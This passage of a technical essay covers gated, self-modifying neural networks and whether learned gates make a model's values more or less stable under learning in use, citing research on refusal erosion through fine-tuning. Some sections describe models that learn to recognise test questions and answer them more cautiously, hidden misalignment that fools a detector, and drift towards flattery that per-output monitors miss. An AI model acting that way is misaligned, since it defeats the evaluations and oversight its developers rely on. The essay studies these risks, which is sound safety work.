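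change in weight = 0.2 × gate × input × activity = 0.2 × weight²

A larger weight makes the unit more active, which opens the gate further and makes the next change larger. The weight reaches 3.1 after ten repetitions and 199 after fourteen. If the gate had stayed at 0.5, the weight would have been 1.9 after fourteen.

*Backpropamine* bounds the gate with a tanh function and clips each Hebb value, so neither can grow indefinitely. But feedback could still push a connection to its limit and hold the gate open.

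### A matrix that computes its own learning rate

In the early 1990s Schmidhuber asked whether a network could run and improve its own procedure for changing weights. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* (1993) describes a recurrent network that receives its own errors as input. Special units let it read and change any of its weights, including the weights that control the reading and changing. It identifies each weight by a binary number. The method needs a lot of computation at every step, and training can easily get stuck in a poor solution. Schmidhuber presented it as proof that such a network was possible, not as a practical design.

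A designer could instead add another network to change the slow weights. But the new network's weights would be fixed, and adding one more above it would only move the problem up a level. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, avoid this by combining all the levels in one matrix, W:

output, key, query, rate = W × input

old value = W × key

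new value = W × query

new W = W + gate × (new value − old value) × keyᵀ

W computes the key, value, query and rate, then changes itself by the delta rule. The gate is the rate squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. The input, key and query each pass through a softmax before W multiplies them. Gradient descent trains only W's starting values. In DeltaNet, a separate fixed matrix computes the key, value, query and rate.

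W has one block of rows for each of its four outputs. In practice, it computes a separate gate, or learning rate, for each block, including the block that computes the learning rates. Experience can change which keys W writes to and how strongly, but the update always follows the delta rule.

Each write moves W's response to the key, including the learning rate that W computes, towards its response to the query. Suppose A and B are two patterns that don't overlap, and W computes a gate of 0.88 for A and 0.12 for B. B keeps arriving as the input, and each time W produces B as the key and A as the query. The first write is weak, but it raises the gate for B, so the next write is stronger. Over six writes the gate rises from 0.12 to 0.18, 0.29, 0.49, 0.72, 0.85 and 0.88. If the gate had stayed at 0.12, six writes would have moved the underlying rate for B only a little over halfway to its value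 for A.

The feedback can also close the gate, and it does so much faster. If W starts with a gate of 0.88 for B and copies a response of 0.12 from A, a single write brings the gate down to 0.18. An open gate admits the large change that closes it, while a nearly closed gate can reopen only through the small changes it still admits. (In a real network the rows that compute the key and query change as well, so the path is less regular.)

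### What self-modification added

Irie and colleagues compared the self-referential matrix with DeltaNet on several tasks. When the networks had to classify new photographs after seeing one labelled example of each of five classes, both got 47.0 per cent right. With five examples of each class, DeltaNet got 62.7 per cent right and the self-referential matrix got 61.4 per cent.

The self-referential matrix did better than DeltaNet when the task changed partway through. The networks classified a stream of handwritten characters, receiving the correct label for each image one step late. The stream then switched to photographs without warning. Their accuracy on the characters was almost the same, but on the photographs the self-referential matrix got 53.3 per cent right and DeltaNet 50.4 per cent. This fits the idea that the matrix can adapt how it learns as well as what it stores.

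In another experiment, one agent learned six video games at once. On new levels, it scored 20.0 with the self-referential matrix, 15.3 when that matrix could not modify itself, and 18.6 with DeltaNet. The standard deviations were between 1.7 and 1.9, so the advantage over DeltaNet is uncertain.

The gates in the game-playing agents stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. A rate of zero corresponds to a gate of 0.5, so the agents varied the learning rate only a little. Most of the benefit probably came from changes to the keys and values. However, the strength of a write also depends on the keys and values, and the comparison doesn't separate their effect from the gate's.

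Self-modification also slowed the game-playing agents. They processed about 1,700 steps a second, compared with 2,300 for DeltaNet and 3,500 for an LSTM.

*Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) later used the same matrix in place of attention in a transformer and trained its starting values to encode a procedure for continual learning. Irie and colleagues caution that such a matrix is not guaranteed to keep serving the objective it was trained for. This is the most general form of the concern about value stability.

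### Weights that shape their own next change

The network in Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, has no separate gate, but its weights influence their own updates. It repeats two operations several times before each action:

read: new activity = a mixture of earlier activities and the weights' response to the latest one

write: new weights = a mixture of earlier weights and plasticity coefficients × outer product of the activity with itself

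Each read passes through weights that the previous write changed, so the same input and reward can cause a different update after the network has learned something. The mixture proportions and plasticity coefficients that scale its updates stay fixed after training, so the network adjusts those updates only through its activity, as *Backpropamine* does. This activity doesn't carry over between time steps, so the network's memory is entirely in the plastic weights.

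Chalvidal and colleagues tested it on a task from a classic learning experiment by Harlow. The agent sees a pair of items five times, in random positions. Choosing one item earns a reward and choosing the other earns a penalty, so to do well the agent has to learn from a single choice which item is good. A network of 20 neurons solved the task perfectly, and its weights changed most when a reward or penalty arrived. Training had produced something like a reward-dependent gate without a dedicated gate signal. Networks that could read and write only once per step did worse.

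In a maze with a hidden reward, the agent collected an average of 86.5 points, compared with 77.7 for a recurrent network that learned through its activity alone, with standard deviations of about 47 for both. The agent also lost less of its performance than the other methods did when the experimenters froze one joint of a simulated robot, a fault that had not occurred in training. In a robot-arm test, the weights carried over through ten attempts of 500 steps each, but every method had modest success on unfamiliar kinds of task.

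### Hope and its self-modifying memories

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) presents the largest of these designs, Hope. Hope builds on Titans, in which fixed weights compute the keys, values and gates for a memory that learns as the model reads. Hope replaces those fixed weights with memories that also learn. For each token, one memory produces the key, another the value, a third the learning rate, and a fourth the retention, which is the fraction of the old memory to keep. A fifth stores the content that the model reads back. Only the query comes from a fixed matrix.

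Each memory also computes its own target by processing the value:

target = memory(value)

error = squared distance between memory(key) and target

new memory = retention × old memory − learning rate × (gradient of the error + a correction for what the memory already returns for the key)

All five memories follow this rule, including the one that sets the learning rate. Each is a small two-layer network, and the outer loop trains its starting state. Like other trained memories, Hope processes text in chunks to save time, so a change to the learning-rate memory affects the gate only starting with the next chunk.

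The output then passes through a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. One block might apply its accumulated changes every 512 tokens, and another every several thousand. If a fast block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still store it. The designer chooses the intervals, so no learned gate controls when this part of Hope updates.

Behrouz and colleagues trained two sizes of Hope from scratch, with about 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

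| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 760 million | Perplexity on Wikipedia text, 1.3 billion | Average of eight language tests, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 24.18 | 17.92 | 53.4% |
| Titans | 20.08 | 15.60 | 56.8% |
| Hope | 18.68 | 14.39 | 58.0% |

Hope also solved every test in a set of simple formal languages that require tracking a changing state, such as whether a count is odd or even, while the transformer failed many of them. But the transformer was much better at exact recall. When asked for one of several similar facts hidden in a text of 16,000 tokens, it found the right one 61.4 per cent of the time, compared with 14.8 per cent for Hope.

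The ablations show that adaptive keys and values help. Replacing the adaptive keys with a fixed matrix raised average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.77, and doing the same for the values raised it to 13.90. Removing the chain of blocks raised it to 13.04. No ablation did the same for the learning rate and retention, so Hope's language results do not show whether it helps to let experience change the gate.

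The continual-learning results come from a different version of Hope. Behrouz and colleagues kept the ordinary attention in Llama 3 models, made the feed-forward blocks update at different intervals, and trained the models on another 15 billion tokens. As new categories were introduced over time, these models classified text more accurately than the other methods in the comparison on three datasets with 70 to 150 categories each.

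In a harder test, the models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. When the languages came one after the other, ordinary in-context learning lost most of what it had gained. A version with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores in-context learning had reached on each language separately. This result supports updating different blocks at different speeds, but it is not evidence for a self-modifying gate, because these models did not have one.

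Behrouz and colleagues do not consider catastrophic forgetting solved. A memory of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information, no matter what controls writing to it.

### When the memory sets its own target

*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts Hope's five memories into a network for image recognition. Without a limit on the size of the updates, training diverged early.

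In an ordinary delta rule, each write brings the memory closer to a target that comes from elsewhere. In Hope, the memory produces the target, so a larger memory also produces a larger target. Peng and colleagues used single matrices as memories, which makes the effect easy to calculate. For every memory, the update becomes:

new memory = old memory × [retention − learning rate × (2 × key − value) × keyᵀ]

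If single numbers replace the matrices, with a retention of 0.9, a learning rate of 0.2, a key of 1 and a value of 4, the bracket is 0.9 − 0.2 × (2 − 4), or 1.3. One token therefore enlarges every memory by 30 per cent, including the value memory. A similar token then produces a value of 5.2, which raises the bracket to 1.54 even if the learning rate stays the same. The learning-rate memory also grows by 30 per cent, which can open the gate further.

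VisionHOPE caps the learning rate to stop this:

largest learning rate = (1 − retention) / distance between key and value

In the example, the distance is 3 and the cap is 0.1 / 3, or 0.033. The bracket falls to about 0.97, so the memory shrinks slightly instead of growing. The learning rate approaches the cap smoothly, which preserves some difference between strong and weak requests. A second limit keeps the correction for old content from overshooting. Peng and colleagues prove that, with both limits, each memory's overall size cannot exceed its starting size while the network processes an image.

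Peng and colleagues' ablations include the test that was missing for Hope. A model with 22 million parameters classified 82.3 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 82.0 per cent when the learning-rate and retention memories were fixed, and to 81.7 per cent when the key and value memories were fixed too. Letting experience change the gate therefore added 0.3 percentage points, a small gain that may be partly noise, since they don't report variation between runs.

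The calculation also shows that this gate has little independence. The bracket is the same for all five memories, so an experience transforms the content memory and the learning-rate memory in the same way. The gate can't learn from an experience that leaves the content memory's rule unchanged. The self-referential matrix has more freedom because it computes a separate learning rate for each block of rows.

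### What stops the feedback, and at what cost

Designers have several ways to keep an admitted change from opening the gate for ever larger ones.

| Method | What it limits | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | The highest and lowest value of a weight or gate | A weight at its limit can't store more in that direction, and the gate may stay open |
| Decay | How long a change lasts | Useful changes fade along with harmful ones |
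| Normalisation | The length of a key, or the total size of a neuron's weights | The length no longer carries information, or strengthening one connection weakens others |
| Step limit | The size of each write | Learning is slowest when the memory keeps most of its content or the new value is far from the key |
| Reset | How long feedback can build up | The network loses everything it has learned during use |

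*Backpropamine* uses clipping because it worked at least as well as the decay and normalisation that Miconi and colleagues had used before. But when Peng and colleagues replaced their smooth cap with a hard cut-off at the same level, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 81.8 per cent. The cut-off applied to about half of all updates, and the network could no longer make those stronger by setting a higher learning rate.

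A network can need decay even when decay isn't enough to keep its weights stable. Removing decay from Hope raised average perplexity from 12.24 to 13.71. But in the example of the gate that copies one unit's activity, a fixed decay of 10 per cent per step exactly balances the growth only when the weight is 0.5. Below that the weight shrinks toward zero, and above it the weight still grows without limit. This happens because the gate's contribution increases faster with the weight than the decay does.

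With a step limit, the more a memory retains, the less it can learn at each step. Under VisionHOPE's cap, raising retention from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the maximum learning rate to a tenth. This suits a memory that has to last for only one image, but over a long period of use, a memory that keeps nearly everything could learn only very slowly.

Resets are the most reliable method, but they can also remove the benefit of self-modification. Irie and colleagues' game-playing agents normally kept their weight changes for a whole episode. When the changes were reset every 50 steps, the agents scored 16.1 on new levels, close to the 15.3 scored by agents that could not modify themselves.

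Frequent resets can also hide slow feedback from the outer loop. If a gate's response to some input grew by 0.01 per cent per step, it would be only 2 per cent higher after 200 steps. After 100,000 steps without a reset, the same growth would multiply the response by about 22,000, unless a clip or another limit stopped it.

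## Would a learned gate make a model's values more stable or less?

If a gated model kept its weight changes for months instead of losing them at the end of each episode, its gate would control which experiences could change its values. A gate that is usually closed might keep those values stable. But the outer loop trains the gate to improve task performance, so the gate might also open for experiences that raise the task score and make the model less honest.

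Nobody appears to have tested this on a gated network. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers further trained ordinary language models that had already learned to refuse harmful requests.

### Reading values from behaviour

A network doesn't store its values in a separate list that an engineer could check for changes. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, infer them from a model's answers to 550 questions on 11 topics. The questions all call for a judgement. "Should we stop immigration?" would qualify, but "What is the current immigration rate?" would not. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The averages of these three probabilities represent the model's value on that topic, and the change during learning is a subtraction:

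drift = average probability of a stance after learning − average probability before

Training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on real chatbot conversations raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability had come within the margin of error of its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same starting model on a general set of instructions raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.01 and of a supportive answer by 0.15. Both datasets are general-purpose, so a model can pick up a political stance from data that nobody chose to teach it one.

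A model can express one priority and act on another, so a fuller test would record its stated opinions, which requests it refuses, and what it does when two of its priorities conflict. Its values are stable if, over a fixed set of such situations, it gives each kind of response about as often after learning something new as it did before. The situations need to supply the relevant facts so that the test doesn't mistake new knowledge for new values. For example, a model that stops recommending a drug after learning it is dangerous has changed its advice without changing its concern for patients. The test also has to compare responses question by question, because opposite shifts on two questions cancel in an average.

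Stability is good only if the starting values are good. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gives an example from simulated societies in which language models played people with assigned values. Few of these personas drifted as their conversations went on. By the stricter of two criteria, 1.9 per cent drifted with GPT-4o and 6.4 per cent with Gemma-4-E4B. Yet many personas with moderate assigned values ended up nearer to the tradition and security end of the scale. The study measured drift from each persona's first two conversations, so most of this displacement must have happened by then, and the personas mostly kept the wrong values afterwards.

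The values a model should have can also change. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that new regulations, shifting norms and newly discovered failures can require corrections after a model's release. A gate that blocked every change in values would block these corrections too, unless developers could bypass it.

### Temporary changes and lasting ones

Weight changes that last for only one episode or one text can still affect what the model does in that time. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) updated models on the user's prompt alone and restored the original weights after each answer. They found that these updates weakened refusals in several smaller models but barely affected the largest ones.

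A reset confines such a change to one answer or one conversation, so the next user gets the model that the developers tested. When changes persist, each one starts from the result of the last, and small shifts in the same direction can add up to a large one over a thousand conversations.

Whether changes persist depends on the surrounding software as well as the network. If a company saved a delta layer's fast weights and loaded them for the user's next conversation, the same equations would produce lasting changes.

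### How ordinary training weakens refusals

Fine-tuning (training a finished model further) makes lasting changes that often weaken refusals, even when the training data are harmless. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on four harmless tasks in a row: general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. At the start, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.1 per cent of a set of harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B answered 3.2 per cent. Averaged over the four stages, the rates were 36.7 and 44.2 per cent.

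In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw a larger loss of refusals after training on much less data. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that refused every harmful request in their test. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, it answered 85.7 per cent of those requests. The training was harsh enough that it also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 66.5 to 52.5 per cent. LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, delayed the loss of refusals but didn't prevent it. With LoRA, the model answered 24.5 per cent of the harmful requests after 100 examples and 58.8 per cent after 5,000.

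A model that stops refusing may still retain some of what it learned about harm. Guo and colleagues followed the signals for refusing and complying through the layers of the altered model. The refusal signal still rose, but the compliance signal overtook it. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the altered one restored 96.9 per cent of the original margin between the two signals. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero. The training seems to have weakened the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it, while leaving recognition largely intact.

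Repair was harder in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), which studied models that train on their own output. The models became less safe even when that output contained nothing harmful, and later safety training did not fully restore their safety. These results may be a better guide to gated networks, which would also learn partly from their own activity.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why harmless data can do this. A model with n weights can move in n independent directions, but its safety depends mainly on a small number, d, of sensitive directions. On average, a random step puts d/n of its squared length into those directions. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million, so random changes should almost never matter.

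Training steps are not random, however. Springer and colleagues prove that training can bend towards the sensitive directions even if its first steps avoid them, provided that the shape of the task's error surface links the two. Early in training, the displacement in those directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the displacement:

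damage to safety ∝ (training time)⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. The proof assumes a starting model that meets its safety objectives perfectly, and it covers only small changes to that model, so we can't use it to predict the result of months of use. But it shows why a long run of harmless-looking updates could be unsafe.

In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider the broader claim that models drift into misalignment by default. They compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Alignment is a very specific arrangement of the weights, so repeated changes should tend to destroy it unless developers keep correcting the model. They also argue that a misaligned model would have to hide its misalignment to survive those corrections, and that hidden misalignment is a specific arrangement too. They conclude that the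 hypothesis is probably false for current agents. One of their examples is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning looks mostly benign although its developers did not train it to be honest or harmless. There is strong evidence that updates weaken refusals, but little evidence that they give models new goals.

### Ways that use could change a model's values

Learning during use adds sources of change that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the 2026 sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three of them.

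Developers choose a model's training data before release and can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. They lose this control once the model is learning from whatever job it has after release. The post compares this to people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time.

A model might also reinterpret several of its values as special cases of a simpler one, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. The post calls this value systematization, a term from the philosopher Richard Ngo. A conflict between goals, an unfamiliar situation, or a new understanding of a concept such as consciousness could trigger it. Developers may encourage such reflection, hoping to make good values more robust. The conclusions from an ordinary chat are lost when the session ends, but a model that learns could keep them.

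Finally, values could spread between copies of a model through shared memories or shared weight updates. Values that favour influencing future copies would spread most easily, and the post argues that most such values are dangerous. The three processes could also reinforce one another. A bad job could teach an agent a narrow bad habit, reflection could turn the habit into a general goal, and shared memory could pass the goal on.

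A gate could keep a model from storing bad habits learned in a badly designed job, but only if the gate's input distinguished those habits from useful skills. When a model reflects on its values, the reflection happens in its activity, not its weights, so the gate would control only whether the conclusions last. If copies of the model share weight updates, a change that one copy's gate lets through could affect them all.

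According to the post, all three are much more serious when updates are unbounded, meaning the model can move arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. The post also distinguishes changes that people can read from changes they can't. Notes in a text file are easy to inspect and delete. Gated weight changes are usually hard to read, but a designer can at least bound them.

### The case for a gate that is usually closed

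*Backpropamine* clips the Hebb values, so each effective weight stays between w − α and w + α, for a positive plasticity coefficient α, however long the network runs, and the developers know these limits in advance. The gate also reduces the number of weight changes. AutoHebb's gate, for example, closed almost completely when the same pair of items kept coming back.

Suppose a model has 10,000 experiences, and without a gate each would randomly move its tendency to flatter users up or down by 0.001. These changes partly cancel, so the typical total is 0.001 times the square root of 10,000, or 0.1.

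| Changes admitted | Drift if all push the same way | Typical drift if they push at random |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 2 per cent, or 200 | 0.2 | About 0.014 |

The gate reduces steady drift by a factor of 50 and random drift by a factor of about 7, but it only slows the drift. After 500,000 experiences, the gated model would have admitted 10,000 changes and moved as far as the ungated model does after 10,000 experiences. Clipping would set a final limit on how far the model could drift.

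The calculation treats the admitted changes as a fair sample of all the proposed ones. Bach and colleagues tested what happens when they are not. Their method is in effect a hand-set gate. For each batch of training examples, it measures the size of each example's gradient, which is how strongly the example pulls on the weights. It drops examples with an unusually high or low error, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median. The gate is 1 for those examples and 0 for the rest. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered, averaged over the four stages of training.

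| Model | Training on all examples | Training on a random selection | Training on moderate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

Selecting examples at random also reduces the amount of learning, but it achieves only about a fifth of the improvement on Qwen2.5 and about half on Llama. The rest comes from the method's choice of examples. The selected examples taught the tasks at least as well as the full set on the Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Bach and colleagues describe the safety gain on Llama as modest, and the model's rate of harmful answers varied widely between stages. On a second set of harmful requests, though, selection cut Llama's rate from 27.8 to 5.0 per cent. The method needs 51 per cent more computation during training.

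Limiting the size of each update did much less. With the best of three limits, Qwen2.5 still answered 31.2 per cent of harmful requests. A smaller update from a damaging example still moves the weights in the damaging direction, whereas a closed gate blocks it.

The method filters examples by gradient size, which is only an indirect measure of damage to values. The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 54.6 for those with moderate gradients. Models with safety training tend to write at length, so learning to give short answers produces large gradients. A harmful example in the model's usual style might therefore pass the filter. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients made all three models safer still, but lowered their task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points.

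Guo and colleagues got weaker results from selecting examples by the direction of their gradients. They chose the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety, using two methods on three versions of Llama. This lowered the rate of harmful answers in five of the six comparisons with random selection, but the rate never fell below 52 per cent. They trained all of the model's weights for several passes through the data, while Bach and colleagues trained a small set of added weights for one pass per task. Selection may therefore work best when something else limits how far the weights can move.

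### Why bounded weights don't guarantee bounded behaviour

The range w ± α limits each weight separately, but a neuron adds up the effects of many weights. Suppose a neuron has 200 inputs, all with an activity of 1, and α is 0.01 for each connection. Each weight can move by at most 0.01, but together they can change the neuron's total input by 2. If the neuron applies tanh, this can move its output from −0.76 to 0.76.

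Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, make a related argument about whole layers. (They are a different team from the one that developed VisionHOPE.) They divide the change in a layer's output into two parts:

change in output ≈ slope × (original weights × change in incoming activity + change in weights × original incoming activity)

The slope is that of the layer's activation function. The second part is small if a layer's weights barely move, but the first can still be large. They conclude that developers have to limit changes in activity as well as changes in weights.

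This goes slightly too far, because the two parts are not independent. With the same prompt, the activity entering a layer can change only if weights in earlier layers have changed, so tight limits on all the weights also limit the change in activity. But small changes can add up from layer to layer, so even a limit that looks tight for each weight may allow a large change across the whole model.

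Their remedy combines two constraints. One penalises changes in the internal features that the model uses when it refuses. The other allows only weight changes that have almost no effect on how a layer processes a sample of harmful prompts:

change in weights × incoming activity on harmful prompts ≈ 0

Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 10.8 per cent of the time with both constraints and 52.5 per cent of the time with ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three tasks. The weight constraint alone did better than most rival methods, so limiting weights can help even without limiting activity.

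However, this constraint restricts the direction of a change, whereas clipping restricts only its size and so permits small harmful changes as readily as small harmless ones. A designer could apply the directional constraint to a gated network by removing the forbidden part of each proposed change before the gate scales it. This would protect only behaviour that the sample of prompts covers. When half of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 30.8 per cent of Llama-2-7B's answers were still unsafe with the two constraints together.

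### The gate opens for whatever helped

If the outer loop's task score doesn't measure honesty, nothing trains the gate to reject weight changes that raise the score through dishonesty.

The flattery example shows how this could undo the gate's protection. Suppose the gate opens only when a user strongly approves of an answer. Of the 10,000 answers, half are slightly more flattering than usual and half slightly less. If users strongly approve of 3 per cent of the more flattering answers and 1 per cent of the less flattering ones, the gate admits 150 changes towards flattery and 50 away from it. The model drifts by 0.1 towards flattery, although the gate still blocks 98 per cent of changes.

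That is about seven times the typical drift from 200 random changes, and it equals the typical drift of an ungated model after 10,000 random changes. If users preferred flattery more strongly, the gate would make the model's values less stable than having no gate. This comparison assumes that ungated learning has no overall direction. If most experiences already pushed the model towards flattery, a gate that blocked 98 per cent of them would still help. A gate's effect on stability therefore depends on how often it opens and how closely the signal that opens it is linked to changes in values.

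Surprise could also be a risky signal. Bach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 answered 18.4 per cent of harmful requests after training on the fifth of examples with the largest gradients, 12.7 per cent after a random fifth and 5.8 per cent after a fifth with moderate gradients. Titans makes larger changes when the gradient is larger, so a lasting memory with the same rule might favour the kind of update that selecting moderate gradients removes. The parallel is loose, because the error in Titans comes from recalling an internal value, while the error in these experiments comes from predicting a target answer.

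A learned gate also takes some control away from developers. In ordinary training they choose the data and decide when to stop, whereas in a gated model the slow weights determine what the model stores, and users supply most of what it could learn from. Anyone who found out what opens the gate could use that knowledge to teach the model. If the gate also depends on what the model has already learned, an early change could make the gate more likely to let similar changes through.

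Developers could keep a second gate of their own. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests withholding updates until a monitor has approved the model's output. Combined with a learned gate, the rule would be:

change in weight = developer's gate × network's gate × proposed change

The network's gate can then make learning more selective, but it can't admit anything the monitor has rejected. But a monitor usually judges one output at a time, so each of the 150 flattering answers might look acceptable even though together they produce the drift.

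The post also suggests regular character training, in which developers retrain a model on its intended values, perhaps daily, before it goes back into use. This could correct accumulated drift as well as single mistakes. Learning in use could even help, because developers could fix a fault soon after seeing it instead of adding another instruction to the prompt.

### Training the gate to keep values stable

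Nothing confines the outer loop to task performance. ANML's outer loop already penalised gating that let a new character overwrite old ones. A designer could do the same for values:

outer loss = task error after learning + λ × change in responses to a set of value questions

The number λ sets how much stability counts. Backpropagation would train the gate on both terms, as it does on the task error in *Backpropamine*. Training would then tend to close the gate for experiences that improve the task score slightly but change the model's responses a lot.

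Researchers have tried parts of this. *TamperBench* (2026) describes Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a language model in two loops. The inner loop simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, and the outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the model stays safe afterwards. The outer objective thus includes a form of value stability, but TAR has no gate, so every update still reaches the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) has since found such safeguards weak. This is discouraging for gated learning but doesn't settle the question, because deliberate attempts to remove a safeguard are harder to resist than drift from everyday use.

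Other methods come closer to a gate trained for safety. *SEAL* (2024) and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) learn which examples a model should train on. Both use two levels of optimization. The lower level fits the model to the selected data, and the upper level adjusts the selection for safety. In the medical version, the upper level balances a clinician-validated safety objective against how well the model fits its task. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses the same two-level approach to find the single safety example that best repairs a fine-tuned model. Each candidate has a weight, and a weight of zero excludes it.

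In all three cases, developers run the selection on a dataset they already have, but a gate in a deployed model would have to evaluate new experiences from its own inputs. No published system appears to combine such a gate with an outer objective that rewards stable values.

Designers would have to train such a system on much longer histories than the short episodes used for most gated networks. They would also need questions about values that are hard to pass with superficial answers. Clymer and colleagues illustrate the danger with a toy model of four numbers, including a model's alignment and the bias of the detector that measures it. Training rewards a good reading from the detector and occasionally nudges the model towards misalignment. Each time the detector flags a problem, training improves the alignment a little, but it also biases the detector a little more towards good readings.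 Over time the reading stays good while the true alignment falls.

A gate could go wrong in the same way by allowing changes that preserve the model's answers to the value questions but alter its behaviour elsewhere. The toy model doesn't show that this would happen in a real network. Clymer and colleagues note that fooling a detector might damage representations the model needs for its tasks, which would make training less likely to produce a model that fools the detector.

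Developers could also select among finished models instead of training the gate directly. In another simulation, Clymer and colleagues gave each of 10,000 agents its own probability of drifting and removed those whose misalignment was detectable. The fastest-drifting agents disappeared first, so the average time before an agent drifted grew steadily, but agents with undetectable misalignment accumulated. Selection worked well when many of the original agents drifted very slowly, but much less well when few did. To select gates this way, developers would therefore need some gates that were already fairly stable and a test that caught most failures.

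Finally, a penalty on change preserves bad values as well as good ones. *Beyond Static Models* proposes an objective that also counts current preferences:

alignment loss = mismatch with current preferences + λ × departure from earlier aligned behaviour

A high λ makes it harder for a user to corrupt the model, but also harder for a developer to correct it. The gate can treat the two differently only if its input identifies who is asking for the change, so a designer would have to provide a signal that developers can send and users can't imitate.

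## How can a model that learns in use be tested for changed values?

Developers test a language model before release on the assumption that users will get the same model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain how learning in use undermines this assumption. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known security holes, and writes secure code by default. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

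Six months later, the test report may be wrong in several ways, even if nobody has attacked CodeBot. Security researchers have discussed vulnerabilities with it for legitimate reasons, so it knows more about exploiting them. Users have objected to refusals, often with good reason, so it refuses less. It may also have learned to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and to answer them more cautiously than other questions.

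Testers can check a model more often as it learns, but if it also learns during the tests, it may learn to pass them. They can prevent this by saving the model's state before each test and restoring it afterwards. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) uses this method in experiments on models that learn from their own output. Holding the gate at zero during a test does not always keep the memory unchanged, because in designs like Gated DeltaNet a separate factor also shrinks the memory.

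In 2026 Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that a model can pass every input-output test and still behave badly after a single harmless update. Anyone certifying a model that learns therefore has to examine its weights, its update rule or its behaviour after updates.

### Testing a path instead of a snapshot

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (2026), propose testing how a system's behaviour develops with experience. They describe a system at any moment by its capabilities, meaning what it can do, and its propensities, meaning what it tends to do, such as refusing certain requests or being honest. A trajectory is the path these take over time. They distinguish three levels of continual learning:

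| Level | Where the system stores what it learns | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| CL1 | The current context | Until the session ends |
| CL2 | An external store, such as saved notes | Across sessions |
| CL3 | The system's parameters, such as its weights | Across sessions |

A gated network behaves like CL1 if its fast weights reset after each text, and belongs in CL3 if they carry over between sessions.

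Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest running many copies of a system in a sandbox, with scripted or simulated users, over many sessions, to find out how its behaviour could change. The testers pause learning at regular intervals and measure each copy's behaviour. They can also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a deployed copy will behave after its next experiences.

The first of two obstacles is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two copies of a model differ by 0.001 on some measure of behaviour and the gap doubles every 100 updates, it reaches about 1 after 1,000 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would delay this by only about 330 updates.

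A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour and settle into whichever one its early experiences lead to. One bad run shows that a bad pattern exists, but good runs can't rule one out. If 300 independent runs all end well, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of such runs end badly. Among a million copies learning separately, nearly 10,000 could still go bad, and real users may behave differently from simulated ones.

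Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose designs that are easier to forecast. Their suggestions include update rules that bring similar states closer together, and circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. They also recommend "gated adaptation", which means preventing a system from accumulating more experience than testers can forecast. A learned gate wouldn't limit experience in this way unless the outer loop rewarded it.

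### Measuring a change in disposition

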